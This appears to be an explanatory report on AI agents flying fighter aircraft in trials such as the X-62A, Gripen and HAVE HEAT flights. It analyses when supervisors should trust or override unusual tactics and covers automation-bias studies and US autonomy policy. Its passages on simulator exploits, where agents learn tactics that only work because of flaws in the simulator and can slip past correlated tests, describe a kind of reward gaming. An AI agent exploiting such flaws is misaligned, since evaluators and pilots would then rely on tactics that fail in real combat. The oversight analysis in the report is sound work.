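The 2025 flights were part of Have Remy, a project in which students at the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin trained agents to dodge missiles. According to Aerospace America, the agents learned in simple simulations with randomly varied conditions, and the best moved on to more realistic ones. At least five agents were tested on the real aircraft, in about half a dozen flights.

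Some of the agents' manoeuvres surprised the crew. To turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose away, where a pilot would have banked left and pulled. The push lifted the people in the cockpit out of their seats before the aircraft dived. Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said he didn't always recognise the agents' manoeuvres as traditional ways to evade a missile.

This strange tactic also came from a simulator, but a real F-16 flew it. The flight showed that the aircraft can perform the manoeuvre, but testing whether it would defeat a missile still relied on a computer model of the missile. The project's members said they wanted to know whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to the aircraft, and all agreed that it had. They weren't judging the agents by how many missiles they dodged, they said, since some were impossible to avoid. Lockheed claimed "robust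 sim-to-real transfer" over more than 100 test points. The Aviationist (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the teams had retrained the agents between flights, which would weaken the claim.

The Swedish manufacturer Saab let an agent from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter on three flights in May and June 2025, the last against another real Gripen. The engagements were at long range, and the agent signalled to the pilot when to fire. The flights therefore provided useful evidence about manoeuvring a second type of fighter, but none about gunfights.

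The flights of April 2026 addressed one of the strongest objections to the trials, that the agents had perfect data. In a project called HAVE HEAT, the X-62A carried a Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that finds aircraft by their heat. The X-62A didn't use radar, and New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* describes its tracking data as noisy. Over eight flights, agents used this data to make 27 interceptions of a real T-38, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). D'Urso (2026) notes in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that the results became public only in August.

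An agent can therefore use a real sensor to find its way to a real aircraft. Lockheed doesn't say how many attempts failed, or whether the T-38 tried to escape. More importantly, an interception ends when the fighter reaches a good position, which may leave room for an error of several degrees. A head-on gunshot requires aiming within about a quarter of a degree and knowing the target's range, which a single infrared sensor can't measure directly. The X-62A's next upgrade will add a radar, which can measure range directly.

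Two other American programmes address the same weakness. VENOM is converting six ordinary F-16s so that agents can fly them with the sensors that front-line aircraft carry. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, which was still under way in 2026, plans fights between several aircraft in which the agents have incomplete and uncertain information. The Air Force has reason to want results soon. Kendall has said that ACE's success contributed to his decision to proceed with collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets that will fly beside crewed ones. Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* reports that the service may choose designs in 2026 for the second batch of these jets.

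With the X-62A's new sensors, the test team could also measure how accurately an agent aims at an oncoming aircraft, which is the most important missing number. The manual lets a pilot point at an approaching opponent as long as the range is more than 9,000 feet, so the team could record how far the agent's nose strays from the target during that part of the approach. The result would somewhat overstate the agent's accuracy at closer range, because a dodging target moves across the shooter's view more slowly at long range. But if the agent couldn't keep its nose within a quarter of a degree of the target even beyond 9,000 feet, a real gun would probably miss at 2,000 feet.

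## What should a human do when a tactic looks wrong and the tests are not conclusive?

A human should let an agent use a strange tactic only if the chance that it is an insight justifies the risk of being wrong. If a mistake would do nine times as much harm as a success would do good, that chance has to be above 90%. An evaluator can keep testing for months, but a pilot has only seconds, so the evaluator must decide in advance which tactics to allow. Studies of doctors and judges suggest that experts often can't tell good machine advice from bad without help. US policy on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing but doesn't specify how sure anyone must be.

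### How sure is sure enough?

Let B be the gain from following a tactic that turns out to be an insight, and C the loss from following one that turns out to be an exploit. Both are measured against overriding the agent and flying conventionally. If p is the probability that the tactic is an insight, following it gains on average

pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive when

p > C / (B + C)

Here p is not the chance of winning. A sound tactic still loses some fights, and B already allows for them.

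Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and conventional flying would average 0.3 against a real enemy. A strange tactic would average 0.4 if it is an insight and −0.6 if it is an exploit. Then B is 0.1, C is 0.9 and the threshold is 90%. The threshold is high partly because conventional flying already works fairly well, which leaves little to gain.

The evaluator starts by giving the tactic a 50% chance of being an insight, and has a test that insights pass 90% of the time and exploits pass 20% of the time. Out of 100 insights and 100 exploits, 90 insights and 20 exploits would pass, so a tactic that passes has a 90/110, or 82%, chance of being an insight. If a second test is just as good and its errors are independent of the first test's, 81 insights and 4 exploits would pass both, and the probability rises to 81/85, or 95%.

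| Evidence | Probability of insight | Average gain from following the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 50% | −0.40 |
| One test passed | 82% | −0.08 |
| Two independent tests passed | 95% | +0.05 |
| One passed and one failed | 36% | −0.54 |

So the human needs two tests. Requiring a tactic to pass both rejects 19 of every 100 insights, but that is acceptable here because each exploit that gets through is nine times as bad as a lost insight.

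The starting figure of 50% may be too high, since training favours tactics that the simulator overrates. Two passes are enough only if the evaluator starts above about 31%. Starting from 10%, two passes raise the probability to 69%, and a third raises it to 91%.

The threshold also depends on whether the aircraft has a pilot on board. If C comes almost entirely from losing the shooter, and a drone is worth a tenth as much as a crewed jet, C falls to 0.09 and the threshold to 47%. An air force could then reasonably try the tactic on a drone before running any tests, while still forbidding pilots to use it.

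### When two tests share the same mistake

The jump from 82% to 95% depends on the two tests making different mistakes. Suppose instead that both use the same flawed flight model, and that 15 of every 100 exploits depend on its flaw. Those 15 always pass. The other 85 pass each test about 6% of the time, which adds about 5, so 20 of the 100 exploits still pass each test on its own.

But now about 15 exploits pass both tests, instead of 4. The probability that a tactic is an insight after two passes is 81/96, or 84%, which is below the threshold. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the 15 exploits would pass those too. Even if all 100 insights passed every test, the probability could not rise above 100/115, or 87%.

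One test with a separately built model would help more than any number of repeats of the first test. If the new test is as accurate as the first and doesn't share its flaw, passing it would raise the probability that the tactic is genuine from 84% to 96%.

Experts can overlook this kind of overlap. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists an AI system's predictions to use alongside their own reading of chest X-rays. The radiologists treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and on average the predictions didn't make them more accurate.

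### The evaluator has months and the pilot has seconds

An evaluator who has reached 82% may have time to run another test before deciding whether to follow the agent or override it. In the example, the second independent test is worth about 0.04 per future fight, because it would usually lead the evaluator to allow a tactic they would otherwise have banned. Over thousands of fights, that gain could easily justify running the test.

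The pilot or supervisor can't rerun the fight. If two aircraft start 9,000 feet apart and fly head-on at 350 knots each, they pass in less than eight seconds. In that time a supervisor would have to notice the manoeuvre, recognise it, judge it and act.

A late override can also be worse than accepting or refusing a head-on pass at the outset, because the opponent may hit the aircraft as it turns away, as Heron's agent often did to Lockheed Martin's. The evaluator's B and C for a whole fight no longer apply at that point, because conventional flying is no longer an option, so a supervisor who means to refuse the pass has to do so before it starts.

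Civil aviation learned a similar lesson after an airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The airliner's crew received an automatic warning to climb but obeyed a controller's instruction to descend. The cargo crew also descended, following their own warning system. International rules now make it clear that pilots should follow the warning system when it conflicts with the controller, so a crew with seconds to spare doesn't have to decide which to believe.

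For an agent, the evaluator could write the decision as a list of approved tactics, each with conditions. For instance, approval for a short head-on burst might cover only uncrewed aircraft, require the shooter to turn away by 1,500 feet, and lapse if the sensors' error exceeded a quarter of a degree. Software could check all three conditions. The supervisor would still need to watch for things the evaluator couldn't have known, such as a friendly aircraft behind the target or damage to the agent's own aircraft.

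The drawback is that a mistake in the approval affects every later fight. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile, and the battery shot it down over the Iraqi border, killing both crew members. The battery's operators had the power to stop it. An override is therefore a poor substitute for finding such errors beforehand, especially when operators have been taught to rely on the machine.

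### Can experts tell good strange advice from bad?

Evaluators can treat a pilot's disbelief as one more test. How useful this test is depends on how much more often pilots doubt simulator exploits than they doubt tactical insights.

Suppose a tactic has passed both independent tests and has a 95% probability of being a real insight, but an experienced pilot says it looks wrong. If pilots object to 80% of exploits and 20% of insights, his objection lowers the probability to 84%, and the evaluator should ban the tactic or keep testing. If they object to 60% of insights instead, the probability falls only to 94%, which is still above the threshold. In this example, an objection should reverse the decision only if pilots object to exploits more than 2.25 times as often as to insights.

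People who regard expert disbelief as a useful alarm think a high proportion of these alarms are justified. Pilots know things that a simulator's builders may have left out, and in the trials they immediately raised concerns about debris, aiming and the quality of the agent's data. A false alarm also does little harm during evaluation, since at worst it leads to an unnecessary investigation.

The opposing view is that experts balk at almost anything unfamiliar, so their disbelief mostly reflects their training. There is some support for this in Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the players' decisions changed little for decades, then improved after programs began to beat the best humans. The players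 also made more novel moves. Perhaps generations of professionals had been dismissing good moves. But the researchers used a Go program to judge the moves, so they would have missed any mistake shared by the program and the players who imitated it.

Direct tests of whether experts can recognise bad advice have had discouraging results. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

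| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a preprint by Qazi and colleagues, reports a more recent trial in which 44 doctors trained to use AI received six written cases and advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others.

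These errors were designed to be believable, so neither study measures how people respond to advice that looks bizarre. The studies do show that people can fail to suspect bad advice when it looks ordinary. In a dogfight, an example would be an exploit that resembles a textbook attack from behind.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events.

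None of these people were flying an aircraft, and a judge usually has much longer to think than a pilot. Still, the difference between the two groups of judges suggests that evaluators should give a lot of weight to an objection that names a missing fact, because they can test it. If the objection is "the wreckage would hit the shooter", they can add wreckage to the simulator and rerun the fight. "Nobody flies like that" is a reason to look for a missing fact, but it shouldn't count for much if a thorough search finds none.

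### What the pilot-trust experiments measured

Air Combat Evolution used real aircraft to study pilots' trust in software. Javorsek wanted to build that trust with the military's existing methods for training people, on the theory that pilots would come to trust software much as they come to trust one another.

In March 2021, DARPA described flights by the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory in an L-29, a two-seat jet trainer. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out commands from software by hand, making it appear that the software was flying the aircraft. An evaluation pilot in the back seat worked on a battle-management task. Sensors recorded the evaluation pilot's physical responses, and the researchers compared how long he spent on his task with how often he looked outside to check on the flying.

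This is a clever measure because it doesn't rely on pilots' own reports of trust. A pilot who keeps looking out of the window probably doesn't trust the software, even if they say they do. But DARPA's announcement gave no figures, and the measure can't show whether the trust was deserved.

To find that out, researchers could secretly alternate a sound agent with one that had a known fault, then compare how often pilots checked on each. If pilots looked outside ten times a minute with either agent, their trust, whether high or low, would not help the evaluator detect a fault. If they looked twice as often with the faulty agent, the evaluator could use that ratio just like the ratio for pilots' objections.

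Pilots can also wrongly extend their trust in an agent from one skill to another. The X-62A's safe record near a crewed F-16 is a good reason to trust its agents to keep their distance, but it is no reason to trust them with a head-on gunshot, which they weren't allowed to attempt.

### What US policy requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves "appropriate" undefined. A person doesn't have to approve every shot, because the directive also covers weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets with no further human action.

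The directive's testing requirements are closer to what an evaluator would want. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", opponents who look for ways to defeat it. The tests must include an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which describes the head-on gunshot well. Five fights against a pilot who had no chance to prepare would fall well short of these requirements. But the directive sets no pass mark, and it doesn't explicitly require a simulator independent of the one used for training.

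It also requires the Department of Defense to show that it can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. The new review would be useful if opponents learned to beat a once-surprising tactic.

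A dogfighting agent might not need the senior review. If a pilot picks the target and the software decides only how to manoeuvre and when to fire, the directive classes the weapon as semi-autonomous, which exempts it from that review. DARPA had roughly this division of labour in mind for Air Combat Evolution. The agent could then choose a head-on attack without the senior officials having considered that tactic, although the testing requirements would still apply.

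The directive is also mainly meant to reduce "unintended engagements", in which a weapon attacks something its operators didn't mean to attack. Flying into the wreckage of the right target is a serious error, but it isn't an unintended engagement. The directive is consistent with the override formula on the general trade-off, because it accepts some risk of failure for the sake of the mission and states that minimising failures doesn't mean never attacking.

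As of March 2026, the directive had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described the update as pending in late July. No new version appears to have been published by late October, so the 2023 text remains the best guide.

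The Pentagon may have changed its policy without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report, the revised doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In a two-second gunfight, a person could probably do no more than approve the tactic beforehand.

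Trump's memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside a system's intended operating conditions. Perturbation tests would check for that directly. The White House also asked for standard methods of testing military AI within 120 days, and for a plan that includes an AI test range. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that chooses targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile that does the damage. On that view, changing an agent's tactics would change the weapon itself.

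Written requirements don't guarantee that anyone follows them. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of more than 300 military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo and are less binding than a directive.

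Three of the officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, though ten projects are a small sample and some were at an early stage. Monitoring is important for a tactic approved at 95%, because about one such approval in 20 would be a mistake, and the evaluator would need records from real use to find out which.
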